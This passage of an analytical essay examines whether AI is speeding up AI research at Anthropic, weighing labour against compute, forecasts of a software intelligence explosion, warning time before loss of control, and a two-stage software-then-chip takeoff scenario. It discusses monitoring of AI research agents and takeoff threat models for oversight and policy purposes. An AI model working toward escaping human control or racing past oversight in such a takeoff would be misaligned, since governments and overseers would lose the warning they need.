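S = L^a × K^(1−a)

S is the pace of software progress, L is research labour including AI's help, and K is research compute, each measured relative to its old trend. The exponent a is the weight of labour. Cotra's square-root rule sets a to one half, and her calculation keeps K at 1.

Suppose instead that labour and research compute each rose to three times their old trend. The equation then gives three times the pace of software progress for any weight a. Benchmark scores would look the same as in Cotra's version, but AI would have had to multiply labour by only three, not nine.

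How much of the speed-up in this example is due to AI depends on the comparison. One could start with the old company, add AI's help and keep research compute on its old trend, or start with the present company and remove AI's help. The two methods give different answers because labour and compute make each other more useful. If software used to contribute half of all progress, as assumed in the table, overall progress has doubled.

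| Weight of labour and compute in research | AI's share of the speed-up if we add AI to the old company | AI's share if we remove AI from the present company |
|---|---|---|
| One half each | 37% | 63% |
| One third labour, two thirds compute | 22% | 46% |

The second row uses the weights that Ho and Whitfill inferred from OpenAI's spending. AI's share is below half by either method with those weights, but it can be above or below half with equal weights. METR and Tadepalli may disagree partly because they are making different comparisons.

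Much depends on whether Anthropic's research compute rose to three times its old trend. The company's spending on R&D compute grew almost fivefold between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, but nobody has published comparable figures for earlier years. If spending had previously tripled each year, a fivefold rise would put research compute at only 1.7 times its trend level. With labour unchanged, the equation then gives overall progress 15–20% faster than before, far short of a doubling. If spending had previously doubled each year, the same rise would make overall progress about 30–40% faster. On these figures, research compute would explain a substantial part of the acceleration but not most of it.

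The figures are rough, however, because they include final training runs, measure dollars instead of chips, and end in June, while METR's measurements run to October. Anthropic may have moved more chips into research over the summer.

Monthly compute figures since early 2024 for experiments, AI research agents and final training runs would settle much of the dispute. The calculation would also need headcount and the growth of software efficiency over the same period. Some of this evidence already exists, since METR had access to headcount, efficiency data, spending on agents and compute for training in many areas. Even with all these figures, the weight of labour would still be uncertain, and measuring it properly requires a trial that varies labour and compute separately.

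The answer affects how much warning the world would get. If extra research compute drives much of the acceleration, progress should slow when Anthropic can't add research chips as quickly, and outsiders who follow its chip supply and finances would have some idea of when that will happen. The company could delay the slowdown by moving chips from customers to research. If AI labour drives nearly all of the acceleration, progress could keep accelerating while every public measure of compute stayed on trend.

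Research compute may also have grown because of AI. Faster researchers have more ideas to test, which makes each additional chip more valuable, and revenue from Claude helps pay for the chips. AI would then be broadly responsible for the acceleration even if its direct share was small. But the feedback loop would still depend on more chips, so this would not be evidence for a software-only takeoff.

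### Other explanations for the faster progress

Sceptics have questioned whether progress at Anthropic accelerated or a few unusual models distorted the trend. The argument began with Mythos Preview, which scored far above earlier Claude models. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggests that Anthropic may have trained it with more compute than the trend would predict. Leaked information put the model in a new tier, larger than the Opus models. If extra compute explains the jump, progress might slow again once training compute returns to trend.

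METR's findings partly answer this objection. It examined Anthropic's training compute directly and was confident that faster compute growth had not caused the acceleration. Mowshowitz adds that someone looking only at public models could still describe Mythos as a one-time jump in an otherwise steady trend, but that the newer internal models make that view hard to defend. The public can't independently check the evidence from these internal models, because it consists of Anthropic's own benchmark scores for models it hasn't released.

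Another possibility is that Anthropic optimises its models for the benchmarks in its own index, which would make their scores higher there than on Epoch AI's independent version. Forecasting AI Futures notes that the technology writer Ramez Naam, a critic of the claimed acceleration, has tried to correct for this by using an earlier Claude Opus model to put Mythos Preview's score on a common scale. This correction is reliable only if the bias is the same for both models.

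A new training method can also speed up progress without AI doing any of the research. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated since 2023 on three of the four measures it examined, and that reasoning models seemed to be the cause. These models, which work through a problem at length before answering, brought a one-time jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. But several other curves fit each measure almost as well, so Epoch AI couldn't determine a precise growth rate.

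This kind of acceleration counts as software progress but doesn't require a feedback loop. People could discover a powerful method, use it for two years and then run out of improvements. This is compatible with METR's view that other causes played a large role in late 2025. In a feedback loop, the pace keeps rising as AI gets better, and one year of faster progress is too short to show that. Cotra writes that a naive extrapolation of compounding acceleration implies superintelligence within a year, but the public data behind METR's estimate fit a one-time increase in speed equally well.

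### How long the signs stayed private

According to Benzinga (2026), Anthropic said in its August risk report that AI made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. It was less confident in this judgement than before, because better models were no longer scoring noticeably higher on its most concrete tests, which had begun to saturate. In early November, Anthropic told investors that it might "imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration, and on 10 November it told them it had met the threshold.

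METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, even though it thought they might already have crossed that threshold. An earlier warning would therefore have mattered mainly for later models. Model 2 finished training in July, but the public did not learn of its role in the acceleration until 5 November, three to four months later. Training a new leading model takes about that long, and Anthropic had finished Models 3 and 4 by then.

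Outsiders know even less about other companies. Chan and colleagues quote OpenAI as saying that AI assistance is used in practically all parts of the company, and Google as saying that AI contributes to almost all work involving code, technical design or research ideas. Neither statement includes a rate of progress. Outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic's rivals have accelerated as much as it has.

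Public signs can also suggest an acceleration that isn't there. Todd calculates that the combined revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an 8-fold annual rate in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold, so combined growth sped up mainly because Anthropic's share of the total rose.

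The people inside a company may have trouble keeping up too. Anthropic checked more than a billion decisions by its research and engineering agents in August, and its automatic monitor blocked about one in 47,000. Around 50 high-priority cases a week reached human reviewers. The checks are designed to catch unsafe behaviour, not to detect faster research, but they show how much companies already depend on AI to monitor AI agents.

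In the statement carried by ETV Bharat, McCandlish said Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its pace within weeks, including where it stands against its safety policy. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, and said the company was still weighing their costs and benefits. Anthropic's analysis can add data, but it can't replace an outside judgement of what the company left out.

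### Evaluators with desks and legal duties to report

Anthropic has also given METR longer-term access. Under an arrangement announced in October, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic can't veto their findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may publicly question those redactions without revealing the redacted content.

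Customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models remain off limits. The exclusion of model design could matter for measuring software progress, since a better design is one way to get more out of the same chips. Evaluators might see that models are improving faster without being able to see why.

The arrangement is voluntary, and the company chooses the evaluator. Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI at first sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, although Anthropic later became more open. Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, which reviews biological and chemical weapons risk, is in a tier that needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

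Chan and colleagues want governments to consider making such reporting mandatory. They point out that existing rules either don't adequately cover AI systems that companies use internally for research or don't specify what companies must report. They suggest standard reports to governments and outside auditors on how much research AI does, how fast algorithms improve, and how far compute, data and training time limit progress. Governments could also require independent evaluations by accredited private auditors or public bodies.

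One item on their list would address the dispute between Cotra and Tadepalli. Chan and colleagues want companies to disclose how they divide R&D spending among people, compute for experiments and compute for running AI researchers. With those figures from several companies, economists could estimate the weights of labour and compute instead of assuming them. Confidential reports would also avoid McCandlish's problem that explaining the speed-up publicly could help rivals go faster.

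Congress could get the existing evidence sooner by subpoenaing Anthropic for METR's full report, as the journalist Kelsey Piper has suggested and Mowshowitz supports. But a subpoena would show what was happening at one company up to October, while the warning depends on what the newest models are doing. If a generation of models takes three months, a quarterly report can arrive after the next generation has finished training. Reports would have to come at least monthly and cover unreleased models to give governments time to act between generations.

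## Surveys and forecasts: how fast experts expect each route to go

METR's assessment ends in October 2026, and how much warning remains depends on what happens after that. Forecasters have made numerical predictions about what comes next, but with very different assumptions about compute. Some hold compute fixed and estimate how far software alone could go, while others assume that compute determines the pace of progress.

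### Three years of progress in one

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) simulate what happens after a company fully automates its AI research, which they define as replacing every human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that each think 30 times as fast as a person. They hold the company's research compute constant from then on.

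They estimate about a 60% chance that software alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years into that time. A year of progress here means a year at the recent pace, from software and compute together. They attribute half of that pace to software, so three years of overall progress from software alone requires six years' worth of software progress.

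The percentages come from running the model many times with random values for four inputs.

| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of software progress right after full automation, compared with 2020–2024 | 2 times | 8 times | 32 times |
| Returns to software research (r) | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Room for improvement before software reaches its limits, in years of recent progress | 6 | 11 | 16 |
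| Number of times the pace doubles when parallel research labour doubles | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The median speed-up of eight is deliberately cautious. Five AI researchers' guesses imply that such a workforce would make software improve ten times as fast. When they estimated each source of gain separately, the total came to 28 times, and a simple formula for research gives 15. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower figure because weaker AI systems would already have found many of the easy improvements.

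Their value for r is also well below the estimates it is based on. They raise the figure of 1.4 for image recognition to about 4, using upward adjustments like those of Eth and Davidson. They then lower it to 3 because compute for experiments stops growing, to 1.7 because researchers can no longer look for algorithms that work only on larger hardware, and to 1.2 to allow for ideas getting harder to find before full automation arrives.

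With all four inputs at their medians, software improves eight times as fast as before, so overall progress runs at four times the recent pace. Three years of progress would take nine months at that speed, or about seven months if progress accelerates slightly, as it does with an r of 1.2.

### Which inputs drive the result

Over a year, the initial speed-up matters most. If the speed stayed constant, three years of progress would fit into one whenever software advanced at least six times as fast as before. Davidson and Houlden treat every doubling of the initial speed-up between 2 and 32 as equally likely, so this happens in 60% of draws, almost exactly their result. Over four months, assuming constant speed gives a badly wrong estimate.

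| Outcome | Davidson and Houlden's simulations | If the pace stayed at its initial level |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years of progress within 1 year | 57% | 60% |
| 10 years within 1 year | 18% | 17% |
| 3 years within 4 months | 41% | 21% |
| 10 years within 4 months | 12% | 0% |

The shortest warnings require progress to keep accelerating, so they depend on r and on how far software is from its limits. Davidson and Houlden regard the distance to those limits as the least certain input.

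The model also assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between labour and compute. At an elasticity of 0.67, the ceiling from the growth models would limit software progress to four times its recent pace and overall progress to twice its recent pace, so three years of progress would take at least 18 months. The 60% figure is therefore incompatible with a low ceiling.

The simulation also assumes that nobody pauses to check whether the systems are safe, which makes its progress too fast. But it holds compute fixed, which slows progress too much given how many chips are already on order.

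### If compute sets the pace

In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) assume in their main model that better algorithms come only from compute for experiments, and that extra research labour, human or AI, adds nothing. They state that this assumption rules out a software-only takeoff, so their forecast can't count as evidence against one.

METR's time horizon and OpenAI's compute for training and experiments both grew at roughly constant rates from about 2019 to 2025. In the model, this means the two growth rates are proportional:

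growth rate of time horizon = c × growth rate of R&D compute

where c is a constant. If compute growth halves, growth in the time horizon halves too, once algorithms have adjusted. Adding human researchers to the model barely changes this, and the horizon's growth then falls by about 45% instead of 50%.

Whitfill and colleagues checked part of the theory on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members share the same algorithms but differ in training compute. Time horizons rose nearly linearly with compute on a logarithmic scale over about four orders of magnitude, with some flattening at the top. They don't consider this result decisive.

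The forecast uses OpenAI's projection of its compute spending, in which growth slows from about 2028. AI that can complete a month-long task half the time then arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Later milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them falls in the slow period. If the flattening in the open models is real, the delays grow further, and even AI that can complete a week-long task half the time arrives seven years late instead of two.

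Warning time is the gap between the warning sign and the danger, so a slowdown that delays both adds less warning time than the full delay to the danger. Suppose the sign is a one-week time horizon and the danger begins at one month, both at 50% reliability. The slowdown delays the first by two years and the second by four, which adds about two years to the gap. On the old trend, with the horizon doubling every seven months, the gap would have been about 14 months. With the slowdown it is a little over three years, so learning of the sign a few months late would matter little.

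### Eight experts and ten superforecasters

Neither forecast gives the probability that acceleration happens at all by a certain date. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) describes a small pilot survey in which METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked about this. The participants were eight people with experience in AI research or AI forecasting, and ten superforecasters, who had earned that title by making accurate predictions on general questions.

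The main question was whether, before 2029, there would be a two-year period in which effective compute grew as much as it had in the six years from the start of 2018. Effective compute combines hardware and software by measuring how much more training compute the older algorithms would have needed to match a newer model. The median expert gave this threefold acceleration a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster gave it 8%. Both groups thought a large acceleration in physical compute was unlikely and that improvements to finished models were the most likely part to speed up.

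The participants then answered again under different assumptions about what AI could do by 2027. If AI outperformed people on open-ended research projects lasting a month, the medians became 20.5% for experts and 18% for superforecasters. Assuming better-than-human scores on a benchmark of day-long research tasks changed the forecasts little, partly because many participants already expected AI to reach them. If a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, the expert group thought a threefold acceleration was more likely than not, but some superforecasters remained much more sceptical.

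The groups differed most on the consequences. The median superforecaster gave each extreme event in the survey, such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year, less than a 0.5% chance, while the experts' medians were all above 18%. Assuming a tenfold acceleration didn't close the gap, because superforecasters expected physical barriers and human intervention to hinder such events. On that view, people could still influence the outcome long after progress had sped up.

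There were 18 participants, so replacing one or two of them could have moved the medians considerably. METR calls the results only suggestive and notes that answers to several questions differed by orders of magnitude.

### Forecasts that let compute grow

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, models both routes at once. It forecasts the time between milestones, which makes its forecasts easier to convert into warning time. The first milestone is the automated coder, reached when a leading company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI ones. The last is superintelligence, AI that is much better than the best people at almost every mental task.

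In AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the leading company's compute grows more slowly than in *AI 2027*. Progress also depends on compute for experiments, which the earlier model of when AI would automate coding left out. Each change moved the forecast for full automation of coding back by about a year, although the first delay also reflects slower hiring. The new model also expects AI to speed up progress less before that point, which added another two years.

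The software loop in this model depends mainly on research taste, the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments. In the median case, taste alone can't sustain an acceleration because each doubling of AI's contribution takes 20% longer than the last, but in 38% of simulations the doublings get faster. Growing compute partly offsets the slowdown, so the model produces fewer very slow takeoffs than it would with fixed compute.

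Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, gives a 30% chance that superintelligence arrives within a year of the automated coder and a 60% chance that it arrives within three. The model's figures are 26% and 43%. His estimates are higher mainly because the model doesn't account for AI's ability to speed up chip-making and the wider economy, and because companies might switch to research that needs less compute.

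His colleague Daniel Kokotajlo questions another result, that takeoff tends to be fast when an automated coder arrives early. He suspects that a late automated coder could be followed by an extremely fast takeoff because of the hardware overhang, the large amount of compute that would have built up by then.

According to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. In August the project reported slightly earlier dates again. It had also begun to simulate the training runs needed for software improvements to take effect, which made very fast takeoffs less likely in its forecasts. Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster, added a 25% chance that unknown bottlenecks prevent any takeoff from finishing in under six months.

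These forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down, and their compute figures date from December 2025. Halstead now expects more capital spending than those figures imply, so the figures are probably too low.

### How the forecasts had fared by late 2026

No one can yet check Davidson and Houlden's forecast, because it measures time from full automation, and even at Anthropic no area of research had reached that level in August. But METR found that the company's progress had nearly doubled in pace, which is relevant to one of Davidson and Houlden's caveats. If partial automation already speeds up research, it also uses up easy improvements, leaving fewer for the explosion they simulate.

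The compute-bound forecast looks weaker. It assumes that time horizons double every seven months, or grow a little over threefold a year, while compute growth holds steady. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the same data, puts recent growth at tenfold a year. It argues that AI depends less on compute than people had thought, because companies can find new training methods that raise capabilities while using a small part of their training compute. That contradicts strict proportionality between compute growth and capability growth. But the delays that Whitfill and colleagues forecast are still untested, because they depend on a slowdown in compute growth that isn't expected until about 2028.

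The same post predicted that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027. Early in 2026, Todd thought AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to accelerate progress much. METR's estimate for Anthropic is evidence against both views.

The next two years will show whether the pilot survey's threefold acceleration is on course. If the first year runs at 1.9 times the normal pace, the second has to run at 4.1 times for the two to average three. This comparison is rough, because the survey measured pace against 2018–2024, while METR measured Anthropic's pace against the company's own recent past.

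The AI Futures Project judged in August that events were moving at 70–90% of the pace in *AI 2027*. At 75%, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027. The project's simplest model gives a later date. Kokotajlo put the speed-up that AI gives programmers at 2 times, with the excess over 1 doubling every five months, and set the automated coder at 20 times. The excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months from August 2026. Using the twelvefold gain from Anthropic's October polls, taken literally, would shorten this to about four months, so the date depends strongly on employees' self-reports.

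### Why panels and modellers diverge

Much of the apparent disagreement between the 60% and 20% estimates comes from differences in the questions. Davidson and Houlden's 60% assumes that AI has already taken over all AI research. The pilot survey, which produced the 20%, didn't assume this, so its participants had to allow for the chance that it wouldn't happen in time. If a threefold acceleration requires full automation and then follows 60% of the time, an answer of 20% implies a one-in-three chance that automation arrives early enough. When the survey assumed that AI could replace researchers, the experts' estimates rose above 50%, close to Davidson and Houlden's. The survey also asked about a longer burst, six years of progress in two, which should lower the answers.

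This doesn't remove the superforecasters' doubts. Modellers extend smooth trends and include only the obstacles they can write into an equation. A forecaster who has watched many confident projections fail will leave room for obstacles nobody has named. Simple models can also understate a known obstacle, which is that millions of AI researchers may not be able to divide the work efficiently. Epoch AI's *The future of AI* lists a July 2026 report on this problem. Davidson and Houlden include a penalty for parallel work, but they had to guess its size.

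Models also differ greatly from one another. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses eight parameters, while the December AI Futures Model uses 33. It also notes that changing one of those 33, which sets whether time horizons get easier or harder to double, could move the forecast for the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. The AI Futures Project has since added two other ways of forecasting that milestone, based on revenue and on how much AI speeds up programmers. All three give similar dates, which is mildly reassuring, though the same people chose the inputs for each.

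Better data would narrow the range. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, finds existing evidence insufficient for forecasting automated AI research, partly because that evidence depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release. METR noted of its May 2026 survey that people struggle to answer complicated numerical questions accurately, and that some participants in the pilot seem to have understood "threefold acceleration" differently.

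### From a probability to a length of notice

A probability of acceleration doesn't measure warning time, because it has no start or end date. In one variant of Davidson and Houlden's model, AI's help grows gradually over five years, from a 10% boost to full automation. The chance of ten years of progress in one year rises from 18% to 32%, mostly because this variant uses more optimistic inputs. Yet anyone who noticed the early gains would have years of warning, far more than in the main model, which starts abruptly at full automation.

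Estimating warning time from the main forecast takes two more assumptions. Suppose that control is lost after three years' worth of progress, and that outsiders learn of full automation four months late, roughly as long as the public waited to hear about Anthropic's Model 2. In 41% of the simulations, the three years' worth of progress would be over before outsiders knew it had begun. Outsiders would have eight months or less of warning in another 16%, and more than eight months in the remaining 43%.

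Lifland forecasts longer intervals, with a 40% chance of more than three years between the automated coder and superintelligence. But people could lose control well before superintelligence, so the usable warning would be shorter. Davidson's 2023 *Takeoff speeds report* for Open Philanthropy gives a median of three years from AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could do 100%, with both compute and software growing.

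All of these intervals start at milestones that are hard to recognize when they happen. A company can have an automated coder without ever having to choose between its programmers and its AI, and nobody can directly observe the share of the world's mental work that AI could readily do.

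## Scenario analysis: when software gains run out and chip-making takes over

Davidson and Houlden hold compute fixed in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, so their simulated takeoff ends when software stops improving. But companies would keep making chips, and AI systems that can do software research might soon do chip research as well. Takeoff could therefore come in two stages, and a lull between them might provide a second warning period.

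### Three loops and three kinds of takeoff

Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and Will MacAskill of the Oxford research institute Forethought expect AI to take over software research first, then chip technology, then chip production. Chip technology, the research and design done at companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, is mental work like software research. But its tasks are more varied, researchers can test many ideas only in physical experiments, and people learn much of it on the job from experienced colleagues at companies that don't develop AI. Chip production includes mining, construction and factory work, so automating it depends on robotics, which has advanced slowly.

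The delay before an improvement takes effect ranges from months for software to years for new fabs, and it also varies within chip technology. A fab can often start printing a new Nvidia design straight away, but engineers must build a better ASML machine and install it before a fab can use it. So even if AI learned to do software and chip research on the same day, the software feedback loop would run ahead.

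Because each loop continues after the next one starts, two other kinds of takeoff are plausible besides a software-only one. An AI-technology takeoff also needs AI to improve chip technology, but people can still build and run the factories. A full-stack takeoff needs AI and robots to expand chip production too. Both are compute-bound, but an AI-technology takeoff can rely largely on existing fabs.

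| Kind of takeoff | Chance that progress accelerates | Possible gain in effective compute before physical limits |
|---|---|---|
| Software-only | About 50% | 12 factors of ten |
| AI-technology | About 75% | 18 factors of ten |
| Full-stack | About 90% | 23 factors of ten, using energy captured on Earth |

Forethought estimates that software improvements alone are too weak to drive a takeoff in about half of all cases. A chip-driven takeoff could still happen then. Adding improvements in chip technology is enough in half of those cases, and adding greater chip production as well is enough in four fifths of them. Forethought calls these numbers very rough, and they leave out human obstacles such as regulation and conflict.

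Hardware research has paid off very well in the past. According to 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, investment in semiconductors grew 18-fold between 1971 and 2011, while the computing power of a chip grew a millionfold. That is nearly five doublings of computing power for each doubling of investment. The comparable figure for software, r, is 1.2 in Davidson and Houlden's median case. Forethought expects the hardware figure to fall if thinking is the only input that grows, and to fall further as chips approach physical limits, but probably to stay above 1. In chip production, twice as many robots can build about twice as much, as long as raw materials don't run short.

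Revenue can also drive the chip loop before AI designs any chips, because AI companies spend it on more compute. 80,000 Hours estimates that frontier AI companies' compute has grown three- to fourfold a year and their revenue four- to fivefold. Some of the revenue growth may come from customers discovering existing products, so these figures don't prove that the loop sustains itself.

### How gains in one loop feed the others

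*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models the economy as a network of research sectors, in which research and automation in one sector make research in the others more productive. For example, better software might help engineers design better chips, which can run more AI researchers. Higher output also pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these technological and economic feedback loops together outweigh the tendency of ideas to get harder to find.

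Feedback loops that are too weak to accelerate progress on their own can therefore do so together. Suppose, in the arrow diagrams of Cunningham and colleagues, that a 1% improvement in software leads to a further 0.8% through software research alone, so the software loop fades. If the same improvement also speeds up chip research, and the better chips add another 0.3%, the total is 1.1% and progress accelerates.

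The 0.3% comes later than the 0.8%, however, because the chips have to be made first. For a year or two, an observer would see the software loop slowing down and might conclude that the danger had passed.

In a simple simulation by Davidson and colleagues, based on recent trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and automating just 5% of research in other sectors leads to a mathematical singularity within six years. They find that bottlenecks don't change this result if AI takes over tasks quickly enough, but that condition is hard to check in advance. Six years is barely longer than it now takes to plan and build one fab. On that schedule, most hardware gains would have to come from better designs and existing factories, unless new fabs were built much faster than they are today.

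### How far software can go on fixed chips

Software must have some limit on any given hardware, since no algorithm could make a pocket calculator do the work of a top expert. In Davidson and Houlden's model, r falls by the same amount with every doubling of software and reaches zero at the limit. If r starts at 1.2, it drops below 1 after a sixth of the doublings between the starting point and the limit. Progress then slows, although it can stay much faster than today's for some time.

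To estimate how much further software can improve, they compare AI training with human learning. A person's lifetime of learning takes the brain about 10^24 calculations, by one estimate. They assume that training an AI able to automate AI research would take about 10^28, which leaves room for a 10,000-fold improvement before AI learns as efficiently as a person. Because both numbers are uncertain, they allow for anything from a 100-fold to a 1,000,000-fold improvement.

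They then ask how much better than the brain a learning system could be. They multiply guesses about separate improvements:

| Possible improvement on human learning | Low guess | High guess |
|---|---|---|
| Much more data than a person takes in over a lifetime | 10 times | 100,000 times |
| A larger share of data relevant to the job | 3 | 10 |
| Better-quality data | 3 | 300 |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3 | 100 |
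| Combining the best of human variation | 3 | 10 |
| A fundamentally better learning algorithm | 3 | 30 |
| Direct communication between copies | 3 | 10 |

The low guesses multiply to about four factors of ten and the high ones to about 14. The high figure is then reduced to 10 because some of the gains may overlap. Adding the gap between AI and human learning gives a total of 6 to 16 factors of ten. Effective training compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so this equals 6 to 16 years of AI progress at that pace. The Forethought essay on the three loops puts the total at about 12 factors of ten, or 13 in its summary, partly because it assumes that the first such AI takes ten times as much compute to train.

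These estimates depend on a chain of guesses, and small changes to several of them add up. The largest historical gain that Davidson and Houlden mention is a hundredfold improvement over three years in the efficiency of training GPT-2. They also cite Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, who doubt that a software-only takeoff would last beyond a factor of ten.

Ord gives several reasons why a takeoff could stall early. Training data may lack information about whole areas of life, especially knowledge that people never put into words. Neural networks might fall well short of the best possible design, and weaknesses in the AI that starts the takeoff could stop the process before it reaches any deeper limit. All of these would reduce how far AI could improve on the same chips.

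### What sets the pace after the handoff

As software gains slow, further acceleration would come to depend on better or more chips. This handoff would probably be gradual. Forethought expects developers to start with the improvements that take the least time and move on to the next-fastest as those run out. After software, the next-fastest would be new chip designs that existing fabs can make without refitting.

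Better designs could greatly improve hardware. Forethought estimates that chip technology could improve about a hundredfold within the current approach and a millionfold if it came close to Landauer's limit, the minimum energy physically needed to erase a bit of information. But the later gains would need new manufacturing methods, such as a successor to ASML's most advanced machines, which Ord expects to take decades. AI might shorten that time, but engineers would still have to build and test the machines.

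When the gains from better designs slow down, companies need more machines in existing fabs, then new fabs and the power to run the chips. How much AI can speed up this expansion depends on how quickly it can get physical work done. 80,000 Hours argues that without robots, a takeoff would eventually stall, because an extra AI worker in a data centre would earn less than its chips cost.

### A timeline with two unknowns

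Suppose an AI company fully automates its research on 1 January 2028, an arbitrary date. The software steps use Davidson and Houlden's equations with their median inputs and no growth in compute. Davidson and Houlden assume that software has recently doubled every three months and supplied half of all progress, so a year of progress counts as eight doublings of software. The hardware steps assume that chipmakers order new fabs after six months of rapid progress and that a fab takes 4.5 years to build, the middle of today's range.

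- **January 2028:** Software starts improving eight times as fast as before, and AI as a whole four times as fast.
- **July 2028:** Chipmakers order new fabs and more machines for existing ones.
- **August 2028:** AI has made three years' worth of progress, roughly as big a jump as from GPT-3 to GPT-4.
- **July 2029:** Existing fabs deliver the first chips designed mainly by AI, if design and production take 18 months.
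- **September 2029:** Software alone now advances no faster than AI as a whole did before 2028. AI has made about 5.5 years' worth of progress in 20 months. This is the handoff.
- **July 2030:** The upgrades to existing fabs are finished, if they take the usual two years.
- **January 2033:** The new fabs are producing chips.

The lull between the handoff and the new fabs lasts 40 months, but progress wouldn't stop during that time. If compute still supplied half of all progress and kept growing at its old rate, AI would advance at half the old pace even without any more software gains. The upgraded fabs would also start adding chips ten months into the lull, so the slowest part could be much shorter than 40 months.

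The length of the lull depends on how much software can improve and how quickly companies can build fabs. The table varies both, with the software ceiling measured in years of progress at the old pace.

| Software ceiling | Time until the handoff | Progress made by then | Lull if a fab takes 4.5 years | Lull if it takes half as long | Lull if it takes a quarter as long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
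| 6 years | 14 months | 3.5 years | 46 months | 19 months | 6 months |
| 11 years | 20 months | 5.5 years | 40 months | 13 months | None |
| 16 years | 25 months | 7.3 years | 35 months | 8 months | None |

Construction speed affects the length of the lull more than the software ceiling does. Building fabs twice as fast shortens it by 27 months, while raising the ceiling from 6 to 16 years shortens it by only 11. In the middle case, the lull would last 22 months instead of 40 if chipmakers had ordered the same fabs earlier, in January 2027.

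A higher software ceiling probably goes with faster fab construction, because more capable AI would be helping to build the fabs. The most likely lulls therefore run from almost four years at the top left of the table to none at the bottom right. Forethought's rapid history, in which chip-making speeds up before software noticeably slows, belongs at the bottom right.

### How fast factories could multiply

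Whether the faster construction times are realistic depends on how quickly an automated economy could grow. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimates this from US government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others. He calculates that if machines did all the work and the economy reinvested its output, it could double about every year, or in well under two years with construction delays. If it reinvested half its output, it would double every 20 months.

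This calculation assumes today's production methods and no new science, so a superintelligent AI could presumably do better. It also describes an economy already made up largely of robots and automated factories. Starting from today's economy, Binder expects the first doubling of output to take several years. Electricity generation would double in about four years, then again in another two. Power could therefore limit new compute even if AI learned to build fabs quickly.

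A chipmaker with enough money could, however, expand much faster than the average industry, at the expense of other industries. Robots and chips would be only a small part of an automated economy's output, and Binder expects investors to outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers.

The supply of robots is less certain. 80,000 Hours suggests that the world's car factories, which make about 90 million cars a year, could produce 100 million to a billion human-sized robots a year if converted. According to Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up*, output can't rise much above current trends until new factories open. The supply of high-precision reducers, gears that let a motor move a joint accurately, limits humanoid robots to about 500,000 a year. That is about 30 times present output, but at most 0.5% of the car-factory estimate.

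Epoch AI's lower limit applies to existing supply chains and should rise as suppliers respond, while the larger figure assumes the conversion has already happened. The lower limit is more relevant to a lull of one to four years, at least at the beginning, and it makes a fourfold cut in construction time less plausible if the work depends on robots.

But AI could speed up construction before robots are common. Davidson and MacAskill, in *When will AI transform the physical world?*, describe an industrial explosion in which AI first directs human workers, then self-replicating machines take over, and finally factories assemble products atom by atom. The first phase would still need builders, but an AI that planned every delivery and caught every mistake might save months on a fab. It couldn't make concrete set faster, and nobody has measured how much of a fab's construction time comes from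 poor planning.

Growth would probably keep getting faster after that. *The industrial explosion*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, estimates that the number of robots will double one to five times before their growth rate doubles. One reader suggested that costs would fall faster than the essay assumes, because a superintelligent AI would learn more from each unit it built. Another objected that a factory powered by solar panels can't copy itself faster than the panels can collect the energy needed. Forethought cites fruit flies, which can double in number within days, as evidence that physical limits are far away. But fruit flies are a weak guide to how quickly anyone could build a chip factory in the 2030s, since a fly's brain can't run many kinds of software.

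### Could people use a second warning?

A lull would be useful mainly because chip-making involves so many people and places. According to Forethought, a software-only takeoff would probably happen in the United States, with power concentrated among the owners of AI chips and algorithms, possibly a single company. Further progress through better chips would also require firms in countries such as Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, and a full-stack takeoff would probably bring in China and the Gulf states. In the timeline, the Dutch government could refuse to let ASML ship machines to a new fab in 2030, but it could have done nothing about a better algorithm running on American chips in 2028.

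By then, governments would also have watched AI make several years' worth of progress in less than two years, so they would no longer need to argue about whether a takeoff was possible. New fabs are visible for years before they open, so inspectors could check the sites and officials could attach conditions to permits and power supplies.

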